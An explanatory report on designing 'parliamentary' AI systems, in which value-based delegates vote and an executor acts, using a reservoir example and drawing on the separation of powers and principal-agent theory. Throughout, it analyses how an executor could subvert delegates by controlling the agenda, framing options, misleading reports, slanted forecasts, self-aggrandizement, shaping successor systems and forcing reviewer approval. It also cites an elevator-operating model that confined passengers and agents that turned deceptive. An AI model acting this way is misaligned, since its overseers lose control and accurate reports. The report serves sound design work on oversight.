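# How a parliamentary AI can keep its executor faithful to its delegates

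## What a parliamentary AI is and what its executor does

A parliamentary AI is an AI system that decides what to do by letting internal delegates bargain and vote, with each delegate representing one set of values. A separate component, the executor, carries out the result, for example by moving money or opening a valve. The executor holds power because a vote seldom settles every detail of how to act, and because it is built to act and so will usually work faster than the delegates can deliberate.

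Nobody appears to have built an AI that governs itself this way. The work so far consists of a philosophical proposal from 2009, a fuller version from 2021, some sketches by AI researchers and one small prototype. Evidence about executors therefore has to come indirectly, from formal theory, the record of human governments, and experiments with language-model agents (AI language models that carry out tasks as well as produce text).

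### The moral parliament

The idea began as advice for one person unsure which moral theory is true, in *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009), a blog post on joint work with the philosopher Toby Ord. The person assigns each theory a probability and imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of welfare, would live mostly for themselves. They might still give part of their income to research on existential risks, because the small utilitarian bloc (a bloc is all the delegates of one value system) would concede other matters to win that one.

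*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence, or degree of belief, in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a flat rule against pork. If she follows the theory she finds most credible, she eats the pork pie, which is forbidden by theories that together hold 60% of her credence. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats linguine with clams, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Her parliament of 100 delegates would most plausibly settle on lentil curry. Few delegates rank it first, but none strongly objects to it, and those who prefer another dish have reason to bargain towards it.

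That reason comes from the voting rule. Under proportional-chances voting, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so an option with 30 of 100 votes has a 30% chance. A bloc of 51 can still lose, so it has reason to compromise with the other 49, and even with a much smaller minority. The drawback is that an option almost everyone dislikes will occasionally win.

Newberry and Ord remove the drawback with a trick that Bostrom had already used. The delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins, "unbeknownst to the delegates", as Bostrom puts it. Newberry and Ord call this a deception and concede that members of a real parliament would eventually notice it. Because their parliament is imaginary, they can stipulate that the delegates don't know.

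In a working AI, the component that counts the votes has to implement a stipulation like that by storing the true rule and hiding it from the delegates. So even before an executor acts, the machinery serving the delegates in the best-developed version of the model has information that they lack.

The proposal also leaves parts of the parliament's procedure unspecified. Newberry and Ord mostly treat the parliament as if it were already in session whenever a moral choice comes up. They list as open questions when to convene it, how to set motions and when to repeal policies. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online thread on formalising the model, reproduces a comment in which Bostrom admitted that he and Ord had not defined the rule for setting the agenda. A person thinking informally can fill these gaps with common sense, but in an AI a component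 fills them.

### From one person's doubts to AI systems

AI researchers adopted the device for a similar reason, to avoid committing a machine to a single theory of ethics. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), ethical theories vote to control one agent that learns from rewards. The theories score outcomes on scales with no common unit, so adding up the scores makes little sense. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) sketches sub-agents that submit their decisions to an internal moral parliament, which could ask people for help when a component is unsure and could perhaps restrain a rogue agent faster than a person could. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes simulated stakeholders who deliberate, negotiate and vote, "and the AI follows the outcome", a clause that covers everything an executor does.

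The one prototype, described in *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023), is a system for answering contentious questions with delegates for deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate consists of three models. A generator drafts an answer in the spirit of its theory. The drafts then pass around a circle, and each delegate's modifier rewrites the others' drafts, looking for wording that suits its own theory and that the rest can still accept. Each delegate's evaluator then scores every finished draft from 0 to 1. The system weights the scores by the credence in each theory and adds them up, and "a very basic Judge" picks the highest total. The delegates, however, believe that proportional-chances voting decides the outcome. Under Newberry and Ord's classification, picking the highest sum of scores is range voting, which they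 match to maximising expected moral value, a rival to their approach.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators, not the bargaining. They gave three chatbots of the time (Claude, Bard and ChatGPT) 40 example answers with human scores for each theory, then had them score 20 more. Their squared error was on average 57% lower than that of chatbots that gave one score for all three theories. The comparison favors the design, because a single score cannot match three different human scores. For example, an answer that permits lying to prevent harm has human scores of 0, 1 and 0.3, so any single score is wrong for at least two of the theories. The system's output was a piece of text, so the Judge had nothing to carry out.

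A parliamentary AI could also come about through a merger. In a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared the choice facing two AIs that want to cooperate to the one facing two companies. Companies can trade, which means paying to bargain and enforce contracts, or merge, which raises their agency costs, the cost of getting managers and staff to serve the owners. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without this increase. They would build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their two utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes), hand over their assets to it, and verify it once, during construction.

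If that works, nobody needs delegates afterwards, and one good inspection is enough to keep the executor faithful. It may not be that simple, because *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proves that fixed weights are generally a bad deal for parties with different beliefs about the world. Suppose one party expects floods and another drought. Each would gladly give up influence in the future it thinks unlikely in exchange for more in the one it expects. To capture all such gains, an agent has to shift its priorities over time toward the parties whose predictions come true, as if it were settling bets. A merged AI could follow that rule without holding a vote, but inspectors would find it harder to check than a weighted average. And as Bostrom noted, many moral theories deny that one should always maximise expected utility. Parties who cannot write their compromise down in advance have some reason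 to keep delegates inside the joint system and continue voting.

Dai's inspection also depends on who carries it out. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, American and Chinese superintelligences jointly design a "consensus" successor that is supposed to serve both countries. International monitors watch the replacement, but the new AI still serves the two AIs that designed it.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for leaving most high-stakes decisions to AI and proposes that, if there are no moral facts, the AI should decide as though by a parliament of the theories people would reach on ideal reflection. The essay's example splits the parliament 50, 30 and 20. Two working systems now cover parts of the process, though both stop at an agreed text. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares ways for a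 group of language-model agents to end a discussion, including agreement by half, 66% or all of them, simple and ranked votes, and a judge. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI agents deliberate on behalf of people and produce a consensus statement.

### One decision, from convening to report

In an example used throughout this report, an AI manages a reservoir, and 100 delegates choose how much water to release on a scale from 0 to 100. Bloc A has 40 delegates and wants 80, bloc B has 35 and wants 20, and bloc C has 25 and wants 50. Every delegate prefers a result closer to its own figure. The executor leans toward 70 because of some accident of design or training.

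Majority voting yields 50, because B and C together have 60 votes to defeat any higher figure, and A and C together have 65 to defeat any lower one. A faithful executor does what the delegates' decision requires even when it would prefer something else, so it releases 50. The executor might be a few lines of code that copy the winning number to the gates, or a language model with broad duties. The more steps of the process it controls, the more ways it has to reach 70 instead, and most of them involve no open disobedience.

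Someone has to notice when a decision is due and convene the parliament. Newberry and Ord would convene it for choices with non-trivial moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. This is sensible, but a component has to judge the stakes. Suppose an old vote set the release at 70 and stands until repealed. An executor that controls the calendar can keep the release at 70 by finding that no choice warrants a sitting, the period in which delegates deliberate and can vote.

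*Framing the options.* If the delegates choose between 70 and 20, 70 wins by 65 votes to 35, because bloc C finds it nearer to what it wants. Against 80, 70 wins by 60 to 40. It loses only to figures between 30 and 70, so an executor that wants 70 and draws up the list of options can get it by leaving those figures out, even though the delegates vote freely and sincerely.

Even a complete list would not always help. Newberry and Ord show that if three equal blocs rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the parliament prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Whoever sets the order of the votes then decides which option wins. The reservoir example avoids this problem because all its delegates judge figures by distance along a single line.

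*Counting.* If each bloc votes for its first choice, a plurality count gives 80 and majority voting gives 50. Now suppose the delegates are told that a lottery will decide, but the votes are secretly counted by plurality. Suppose also that a delegate's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the distance between the release and their preferred figure. Every bloc would then prefer any certain release between about 42 and 60 to the lottery, so they could all agree on 50. If time runs out before they do, each bloc votes for its favourite, as it should under a real lottery, and the plurality count gives 80. Had blocs B and C known the real rule, they would have prevented this by casting their combined 60 votes for 50. A component that knows the real rule and also decides when bargaining closes can therefore move the result from 50 to 80.

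*Translating* the vote means turning "Release 50" into a mandate, the instruction the executor receives together with its limits. *Habermolt* includes a scale for grading consensus statements, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). A 4 specifies the actor and the binding parameters, while a 3 is a concrete recipe with at least one parameter missing. The reservoir vote is a 3 because it doesn't specify the period over which the 50 applies. For example, releasing 70 for five days and nothing for two averages exactly 50 over a week.

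*Timing.* If the delegates vote once a day and the executor can adjust the gates every minute, it can release a lot of water before the next vote, and the delegates can't get that water back. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* and Ouwerx and colleagues count speed among the merits of an automated parliament, but they compare it with human overseers, whereas the reservoir's delegates have to keep up with their own executor.

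*Acting.* The executor opens the gates. It may simply open them to 70, which is the crudest deviation and probably the easiest to catch. Other acts have larger effects because they change the parliament itself. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, one participant reports from two workshops on an AI with a voting-like value system that builds a more powerful successor. Value systems that the successor would keep vote for it, and those it would drop vote against it, so at the reservoir A and C could vote 65 to 35 for a successor that excludes B. No voting system tried at the workshops reliably prevented this. The alternative was a special rule for successors, which needs a definition of "successor" without loopholes. An executor that decides which software updates meet the definition influences who sits in the next parliament. It could also use such steps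 to enlarge its own authority. In human governments this is called executive aggrandizement, in which an executive gradually weakens the checks on itself, usually by legal means.

*Reporting.* The delegates learn what happened from some record. If the executor writes it, a true entry such as "average release this week: 50" may still mislead them by hiding how much the releases varied. The pretended lottery creates another problem, because the delegates will believe in it only while they have little information. Suppose the blocs vote for their first choices five times and learn that 80 won every time. A real draw would produce that run about one time in a hundred, so delegates who can calculate the odds would stop believing in the draw. The designer must therefore hide the tallies or the outcomes, or erase the delegates' memory. Contributors to the same thread proposed more concealment, including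 dummy bills that nobody would carry out and delegates who forget having voted on an issue before. These ideas may well improve the bargaining, but they also get the delegates used to not checking what they are told.

### Principals, agents and what each can see

Economists and political scientists call a party that hands over a task the principal and the party that performs it the agent. Owners and managers are one example, and voters and ministers are another. Here the delegates as a body are the principal and the executor is the agent. Agency loss is the gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent brings about. If the delegates vote for 50 and the executor releases 70, the loss is 20 points on the release scale.

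An agent can cause such a loss because it has hidden information, meaning it knows something relevant to the choice that the principal does not. The executor reads the inflow sensors. If it tells the delegates that heavy rain is coming, bloc C may switch to 70, and the delegates cannot tell whether the forecast was honest. The secret counting rule is also hidden information, though the designer hid it on purpose.

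Hidden action is a different problem, in which the principal sees a result but not the conduct that produced it. For example, the delegates may find the reservoir lower than they expected. The executor may have opened the gates too far, or a dry week and a faulty valve may have lowered the water, and the delegates can't tell which from the water level alone. More sensors help with this. They help less with a slanted forecast, where the delegates can see what the executor did but can't judge whether it was right.

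An executor can cause agency loss without intending to. Even an unbiased executor causes a loss if it misreads "50" as a ceiling for each hour.

Unlike a manager with a single owner, a parliamentary AI's executor has a divided principal. A release of 70 is 20 points away from the figure the delegates voted for, but it is only 10 points away from what bloc A wanted, compared with 30 for the voted figure. Bloc A's delegates, 40% of the total, would therefore prefer the unfaithful executor to the faithful one, and they are among those who would have to vote to correct it.

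## Choosing what kind of component executes

A parliamentary AI can carry out its decisions in at least five ways. It can use a fixed program that runs decisions written as code, or a learned agent, such as a language model, that works under a mandate. It can use an executor that stays in office only while the delegates support it, as a cabinet does. It can divide the work among several executors or among the blocs. Or the delegates can act directly, without an executor. A real design would probably mix these, for example by letting a learned agent choose the gate settings while a fixed program moves the gates.

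All five leave some component with discretion, which is the range of actions it may choose among without a new vote. They differ in which component has that discretion and in what the delegates give up to keep it small.

### Which powers to separate

The usual argument for a separate executor is the separation of powers. *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (Sunstein, 2025) argues that this phrase covers six different prohibitions, each with its own justification. Sunstein writes about the US Constitution and leaves out parliamentary systems, but a designer can still test whether each justification applies to a parliamentary AI. The delegates correspond to the legislature and the executor to the executive. A court's counterpart would be a reviewer, a component that rules on what a vote means and whether the executor obeyed it.

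| Prohibition | Sunstein's main reason | What it would forbid at the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature may not execute | People face coercion only if two bodies agree to it | Delegates moving the gates themselves |
| The legislature may not judge | Lawmakers will rarely find their own law unconstitutional | Blocs A and C ruling that their vote to exclude B was within the rules |
| The executive may not legislate | It needs permission before it can act against anyone | The executor choosing a release nobody voted for |
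| The executive may not judge | It would settle disputes in its own favour | The executor ruling that 70 complies with a vote for 50 |
| The judiciary may not legislate | Judges lack accountability and the necessary information | The reviewer replacing 50 with a figure it prefers |
| The judiciary may not execute | Judges lack accountability and the necessary information | The reviewer operating the gates |

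Every parliamentary AI with an executor needs the two prohibitions on the executive. Sunstein calls the ban on executive lawmaking a strong candidate for first place among the six prohibitions. He argues that legislatures may grant an executive wide discretion, but that its authority "must always be granted, not asserted". A legislature may be deadlocked or too slow in an emergency, such as a storm between two sittings, but Sunstein would still refuse the US president a general emergency power at home. Delegates can vote on storm instructions in advance, so that the executor's response still rests on a grant.

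The ban on judging allows more exceptions. American agencies decide disputes every day, and Sunstein accepts this as long as courts supervise them. Courts may also give weight to an agency's reading of a law without being bound by it. An executor could similarly interpret an unclear vote provisionally and explain its interpretation, as long as the reviewer makes the final decision.

The ban on legislatures executing laws is much less useful for a parliamentary AI. Sunstein defends it mainly by pointing to prosecutors, who protect liberty when they decline to enforce a law, but an executor that declines to carry out a vote is unfaithful to its delegates. Sunstein also concedes that a lazy or captured executive can make the second layer worse than the problem it was meant to solve. A designer might want some component to refuse votes that would harm people outside the AI. But if the executor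 is that component, its own leanings will influence which votes it refuses.

Letting delegates judge their own votes usually does little harm, because a majority that dislikes an interpretation can vote again. It does become a problem when a rule protects one bloc from the others, as a rule about successor systems would protect bloc B. Restricting any reviewer also matters, because otherwise the reviewer's lean toward something else may just replace the executor's lean toward 70.

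Sunstein says all six prohibitions rest on empirical judgments about how institutions behave. He trusts judges more than officials partly because judges have secure jobs and their own professional traditions. A reviewer built from the same language model as the executor has neither, so giving it a different title does not make it independent.

### Delegates who act directly

If the delegates vote on every movement of the gates, no executor has any discretion to misuse. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, warns against a similar arrangement in single agents that plan, execute and evaluate their own actions. Ruan calls this a Logic Monopoly and proposes giving rule-making, execution and judgment to separate branches. As evidence of the problem, Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises although nothing explicitly rewarded deception.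 Ruan supports the remedy only with a worked example on paper, about settling cross-border payments.

A parliament acting directly is less of a monopoly than a single agent, because its blocs have different goals and reason to watch one another. The danger remains where a majority is stable, because if A and C agree to act against B, B has nobody to appeal to.

The main drawback of direct action is the time it takes. Adjusting the gates once a minute would take 1,440 votes a day, and delegates who voted that often could hardly deliberate. Direct action suits decisions that are rare, slow and hard to reverse, such as approving a successor or changing the voting rule. An extra hour of debate does little harm there, and the delegates have the most reason to keep these decisions away from an executor.

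### A fixed program

A fixed program is the fastest option. It can read "release 50" and set the gates at once, as often as necessary, and it isn't biased toward 70 unless someone programmed it to be. It suits only decisions that depend on a few measurable numbers and recur under conditions the programmer could foresee. If a valve jams or someone falls into the spillway, the program keeps releasing 50 unless its author planned for that case.

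Some discretion therefore passes to the program's author, and some to whoever supplies its inputs. If a program adjusts the gates according to a sensor reading, a false reading can make it release too much.

The most detailed design of this kind is AgentCity, from April 2026, which applies the three-branch division to an economy of AI agents with different human owners. Agents make the rules, software executes them, and people settle disputes. The agents represent owners rather than value systems, but AgentCity, like a parliamentary AI, has to turn votes into actions.

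Its rules come in three tiers. People write the top tier, which covers who may take part and what the economy is for, and the middle tier, which sets the procedures. The agents cannot change these two tiers. They vote only on the bottom tier, which consists of smart contracts for particular pieces of work. Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain that run as written.

A proposal needs at least five sponsors. A clerk agent called the Regulator publishes performance data, and the agents take a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds in random speaking order. They then rank all the proposals, and the vote counts only if 60% of the agents take part. The winner is the proposal that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons. Software checks that the winner stays within budget, that agents exist that can do the work, that it respects the separation of branches, and that its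 tasks fit together.

In the next step, another clerk agent, the Codifier, replaces an executor's judgment by filling in a contract template from a registry with the approved values. The designers give it no discretion over the contract's logic. A final check compares each parameter in the contract with the approved proposal and rejects the contract if any differs.

At the reservoir, the template might have blanks for the release, the period and the starting day. The delegates vote for a release of 50 for seven days, starting Monday. If the Codifier writes 70 for the release, the check fails and the gates don't move. This helps because it blocks the crudest way of changing what the delegates voted for.

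It doesn't remove discretion from the whole process, though. The comparison works only if the approved proposal already contains exact values. AgentCity's proposals begin in ordinary language, so someone has to turn "a moderate release this week" into a number, and whoever does that has interpreted the vote before the check begins. (The next section takes up how to write votes that leave less to interpret.)

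The templates also limit what the agents can decide. Agents cannot add templates to the registry, so if every reservoir template specifies a constant flow, they can't choose to release more water at night. People control the registry in AgentCity, but if a parliamentary AI's executor maintained it, the executor could quietly shape the delegates' options.

The design also assumes that its four clerks are honest. The Registrar enrols participants, the Speaker runs the deliberation, the Regulator supplies evidence and checks compliance, and the Codifier writes the contract. Together they handle most of the steps from convening the parliament to translating its vote, and the main threat analysis treats them all as trusted infrastructure.

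An appendix covers the case of a dishonest Codifier. The automated checks would catch a contract with missing access controls or with its tasks connected in the wrong order, but not a hidden instruction in the code that activates only on a particular input. The designers estimate that a trained human reviewer would notice such an instruction 30% to 50% of the time, so it would survive 50% to 70% of the time if the service that compiles the code were also compromised. These numbers are guesses, but the designers call that survival rate unacceptably high for critical infrastructure, which would include most reservoirs.

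The biggest gap in the claim that software executes is that agents do most of the work, often through services they have built. The software contract only assigns tasks, holds the money and blocks output that breaks a rule. AgentCity explicitly does not guarantee that a service's internals work correctly. Its checks can confirm that the registered code is running and that the output looks right, but not what the code was meant to do.

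Agents bid for this work, and the scoring formula favours incumbents. A bid's score is 60% quality, meaning the agent's reputation multiplied by its fit with the task, and 40% price, meaning the share of the budget left unspent. If two agents both fit a task perfectly, one with a reputation of 0.9 can ask for the whole budget and still score 0.54. A new agent, which starts with a reputation of 0.5, would have to bid below 40% of the budget to beat it. The rule against monopolies still lets one agent take up to about 63% of the assignments. AgentCity separates legislating from executing, but the same agents do both, so they can support contracts that suit their own skills.

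AgentCity registers 23 hypotheses for its main experiment, with 200 agents, 200 rounds and 40 runs. The April paper reports only small pilots with five agents and simulated contracts, and no results from the full experiment appear to have been published since. One hypothesis directly relevant to the choice of executor is that agents comply more when contracts enforce the rules than when their prompts only state them. Confirming it would be a good argument for putting limits into code, but would not show that the Codifier is faithful, because the experiment assumes honest clerks and measures the Codifier's accuracy only as a secondary outcome, with no hypothesis attached.

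### A learned agent with a mandate

A learned agent can cope with the jammed valve. The delegates can vote for an aim, such as keeping the town dry during repairs, and let the agent work out how to achieve it. This kind of executor suits tasks where the delegates agree on the result but can't predict what steps it will take.

The agent then decides whatever its mandate leaves open. It may misread the mandate, or use that freedom to move toward the release it prefers. It is also harder for the delegates to inspect, because nobody can work out a trained model's future choices by reading its weights, as a programmer can with a short program.

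A designer can work on both an agent's character and its permissions. Training shapes what the agent is disposed to do, while rules enforced at runtime determine what it may do, whatever its disposition. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda about agents that run buildings, draws this distinction and treats the two as complements, arguing that no political community has relied on good character alone.

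At the reservoir, the delegates could let a learned agent choose the release each hour while a small fixed program blocks any setting outside 45 to 55. An agent leaning toward 70 could then go no higher than 55, which cuts the agency loss from 20 points to 5. But the program would also block 80 during a flood that required it, unless the delegates had provided for that. It also would not protect against a slanted forecast, which the agent might use to persuade the delegates to vote for 70 themselves.

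### An executor that needs the delegates' support

Under cabinet government, a parliament gives the cabinet discretion instead of specifying everything in advance, and removes it when it loses support. The classic account is Bagehot's *The English Constitution*, in which the essay on the cabinet first appeared in May 1865. Bagehot thought the real merit of the British system was "the nearly complete fusion of the executive and legislative powers" through the cabinet, a committee that the legislature selects to govern. The usual theory credited the system with separating those powers.

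This contradicts Sunstein less than it seems to. A cabinet draws its members from parliament but still needs parliament to pass a law. A parliamentary AI could likewise choose its executor from the delegates, or dismiss it at will, and still forbid it to act without a grant of authority.

This arrangement lets delegates replace the executor without proving a breach. They can do so if the reservoir is lower than they expected and the explanations don't convince them. That helps with hidden action, although they will sometimes dismiss a good executor after a dry week. The arrangement suits broad, continuing jobs where results are easier to judge than methods and a replacement is ready. It is a poor fit for acts that can't be undone, because dismissal comes afterwards.

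Dismissal also depends on a majority, and the delegates want different things. This can work well on a single issue. If the executor releases 70 and everyone knows it, B and C have 60 votes to replace it with one that will release 50. Bargains across several issues are less secure. In Bostrom's example of the 90% egoist, the small utilitarian bloc made concessions to win a donation. Once the egoist delegates have received their side of the deal, an executor that quietly drops the donation still has the support of 90 delegates out of 100. The prospect of future deals gives the egoists some reason to insist on the donation, but only if the utilitarians would find out if it wasn't made.

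So an executor that depends on majority support may be faithful to the majority rather than to the decision. This is a serious defect in a moral parliament, whose main attraction is that small blocs can win what matters most to them. A designer who wants a dismissible executor would have to give minorities some way to enforce a bargain, perhaps by appealing to the reviewer.

The threat of dismissal may also have little effect on a machine. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* says that sanctions in an electronic institution "bite only insofar as agents value what the institution controls". Dismissal can stop an executor that is indifferent to keeping its position, but the threat of it can't deter one. An executor that does want to keep its position has a motive to slant its reports. A parliamentary AI should also leave out the cabinet's power in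 Bagehot's Britain to have Parliament dissolved after losing a vote.

### One executor or several

A designer who distrusts a single executor may want to split its power. Alexander Hamilton argued against this in *The Federalist 70*, written in March 1788 under the shared pen name Publius. He was defending the single president in the proposed US Constitution.

Hamilton argues in part that one person can act more decisively, secretly and quickly than a group, and that these qualities decline as the group grows. He accepts that disagreement is useful in a legislature, where haste usually does more harm than good. But he argues that opposition to a law should end once it passes, and that a divided executive can keep obstructing it until the last step of carrying it out.

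Hamilton gives more weight to responsibility. When several people share an office, each can blame the others, and the public can't tell whom to remove. New York's governor shared the power of appointment with a council, and after scandalous appointments each side blamed the other. Hamilton therefore thinks a council whose consent the executive needs is "almost always a cloak to his faults" rather than a safeguard. He adds that a small group can easily conspire, and that its members' combined influence makes it more dangerous than any one of them. A group would be safe only if it were too large for its members to combine.

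This is an advocate's essay, and its historical evidence is a handful of episodes, mostly Roman. Some of the reasoning depends on pride and rivalry, which software need not have. The point about blame applies well to machines. If three executors each control some gates and the release comes to 57 instead of 50, nobody can tell from the water level which one is responsible. The point about combination may apply even more strongly, since copies of one language model can make the same mistake without conspiring. AgentCity proposes having several agents repeat high-value tasks and comparing their answers, but notes that if all the agents run on the same model, their errors become almost perfectly correlated and the comparison catches much less.

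Hamilton's praise of secrecy and dispatch needs more caution here because those qualities let an executor act before slower delegates can respond. He could welcome them because he also expected the public to watch a single president closely and replace a bad one. A single executor that the delegates can't observe has the same secrecy and dispatch without that safeguard.

His essay also suggests a better way to divide the work, by subject, which keeps responsibility clear. He writes that Rome's two consuls avoided many quarrels by drawing lots to decide which would govern the city and which would command in the provinces. At the reservoir, one executor could run the gates while another read the sensors and made the forecasts. The gate executor could not slant the forecasts, and the forecaster could not open a gate. The two would need to coordinate, and each would still have discretion within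 its own job.

If two executors must agree on an act, it isn't carried out when they disagree. This suits a large transfer of money, where a delay does little harm and a mistake may be permanent. It is risky at a reservoir during a flood, because a disagreement leaves the gates where they are.

Execution could also be divided among the blocs. Suppose each bloc controls gates in proportion to its delegates, so A can release up to 40 points, B up to 35 and C up to 25. A wants a total of 80 and opens its gates fully, adding 40. B wants 20 and closes its gates. C wants 50 and opens its gates enough to add the remaining 10. The total happens to match the result of the majority vote. If C had wanted 30, however, a majority vote would have produced 30, while A's gates alone would have released 40. The blocs would be using their gates to fight over the total, and the vote would have no effect. This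 arrangement suits decisions that can be divided into separate parts, such as a charity budget of which each bloc spends its own share.

### Measured costs

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) tested such forms in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*. They modelled seven organisations of language-model agents on historical governments and compared them with a single agent, running each arrangement on three models with the same software. The table gives average scores, in percent, for five of the eight arrangements on 23 short tasks such as drafting emails and managing calendars.

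| Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| One reviewer that can send plans back | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| Five reviewers in sequence | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Parallel executors under a coordinator | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| A proposer and seven voters | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

No arrangement was best on every model, and adding a reviewer could help a great deal or do harm. With Kimi, the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before it approved anything. To prevent such loops, the software has an optional setting that forces approval after a set number of rejections. In a parliamentary AI, an executor could exploit this by resubmitting a release of 70 until the reviewer had to accept it.

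The sizes of these gaps are probably unreliable, because each figure comes from one run on a small set of tasks, with models that are now well behind the best. On a second benchmark of 104 longer tasks, the gap between the best and worst arrangements shrank from about 60 points to about 10, and Kimi went from the weakest model to the strongest. Another limitation is that the experiment measured whether the agents completed tasks, which is a matter of competence, and a very competent executor can still release 70.

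Fei and colleagues conclude that systems should be able to change their organisation as tasks and models change, and they propose adding a layer that does this automatically. The cost evidence somewhat supports that flexibility for a parliamentary AI, but the layer would decide how much power the executor has and who reviews it. If the executor ran that layer, it could loosen its own supervision whenever a reviewer slowed it down. The delegates would have to choose the organisation themselves, or at least vote in advance on which forms are available and when each applies.

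## Turning a vote into an instruction

Whatever kind of executor the delegates choose, some component has to turn their vote into a mandate. AgentCity's Codifier copies the vote, which is enough only if the vote already contains exact numbers. Most votes leave more open, because words are vague, unforeseen events occur, and separate majorities can contradict one another.

### Vague words

Suppose the reservoir's delegates vote to "cut releases if drought is likely", and the forecast then puts the chance of drought at 40%. Bloc B, which wants low releases, will probably call that likely, and bloc A will not. The vote sets no threshold, so the executor has to pick one, and an executor that leans toward 70 has a reason to pick a high threshold.

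Delegates may well choose such words on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that vague drafting helps legislators agree, because each can vote for the meaning they prefer. A moral parliament rewards compromise, so its delegates will often be tempted to do the same. If the blocs settle on "likely" because they can't agree on a number, the executor is left to resolve their disagreement.

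Even wording that looks exact can depend on a guess about its purpose. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, cites the War Powers Resolution, a US law under which the president must end certain military action within sixty days unless, among other exceptions, Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, but nobody thinks this still satisfies the condition. Readers understand that Congress was trying to stop presidents from fighting without its approval, so they look for a declaration about the present conflict. A mandate that allows higher releases once "the delegates have approved them" needs to be read the same way, or one approval from last spring would permit high releases forever.

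The reader of an instruction can also guess its meaning badly. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, operated a simulated elevator during a deadly epidemic and a lockdown. Its instructions were the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. When a couple asked for the lobby, it shut the doors and kept them inside. After 16 hours, with one passenger crying, it still refused to let them out, on the grounds that the virus was the greater danger. Asimov's laws don't specify how to weigh one harm against another, so the model had to decide that itself.

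### Cases nobody foresaw

An instruction that covered every possible event would be what economists call a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why people routinely fail to write one. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits exceptions that the parties intend: no delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, and no payment if the peas are rotten. People can't imagine every event, and covering the ones they can imagine takes effort. They also leave out conditions that a court could not verify. Sometimes they leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later.

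Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same reasons apply to an AI's reward function, which gives a learning system a numerical score for how good each outcome is. They call errors in it "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify a reward for each. A parliament's mandate has the same weakness, and the delegates must also find a majority for every clause they add.

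Human agents fill gaps in a contract with norms from outside it. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase later appears in its path and it is rewarded only for carrying boxes, it will knock the vase over. A person hired on the same terms will walk around the vase, because she knows that courts and future employers would hold the damage against her and that she would feel guilty. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

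Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI with human values will need a similar outside source of norms. They want AI that can predict which actions the surrounding community would condemn, rather than a fixed list installed by designers, because the right answer changes with the situation. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, perhaps nobody will care about the vase.

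Current language models have learned much of this common sense from human writing and would probably spare the vase. The problem is harder in a parliamentary AI, because the blocs represent different values. A utilitarian bloc and a bloc that treats property rights as absolute may both want to protect vases but disagree about when breaking one is justified. Implied terms can fill the least important gaps, where the blocs share a norm.

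Adding clauses doesn't always help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report a finding from contract economics that rewarding an agent for the tasks its principal can measure can draw effort away from the tasks the principal can't. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. At the reservoir, sensors measure the release every minute, but perhaps nobody measures erosion of the riverbank. An executor rewarded only for keeping the release close to 50 may adjust the gates constantly and wear the bank away. A looser target could bring the delegates closer to what they wanted.

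Economists also ask who should decide when a contract has a gap. One answer is to give authority to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect the result most, which in some cases means selling the firm to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to giving an AI its principal's full goals instead of a narrow task. Delegates can't easily do this with their executor because they have no single set of goals to give it.

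### Majorities that contradict one another

A parliament can contradict itself even if every word is clear and every delegate is consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose the release stands at 50 and the delegates vote on three statements.

| Bloc | Delegates | Drought is likely | If drought is likely, cut releases | Cut releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
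| A | 40 | Yes | No | No |
| B | 35 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 25 | No | Yes | No |
| Votes in favour | | 75 | 60 | 35 |

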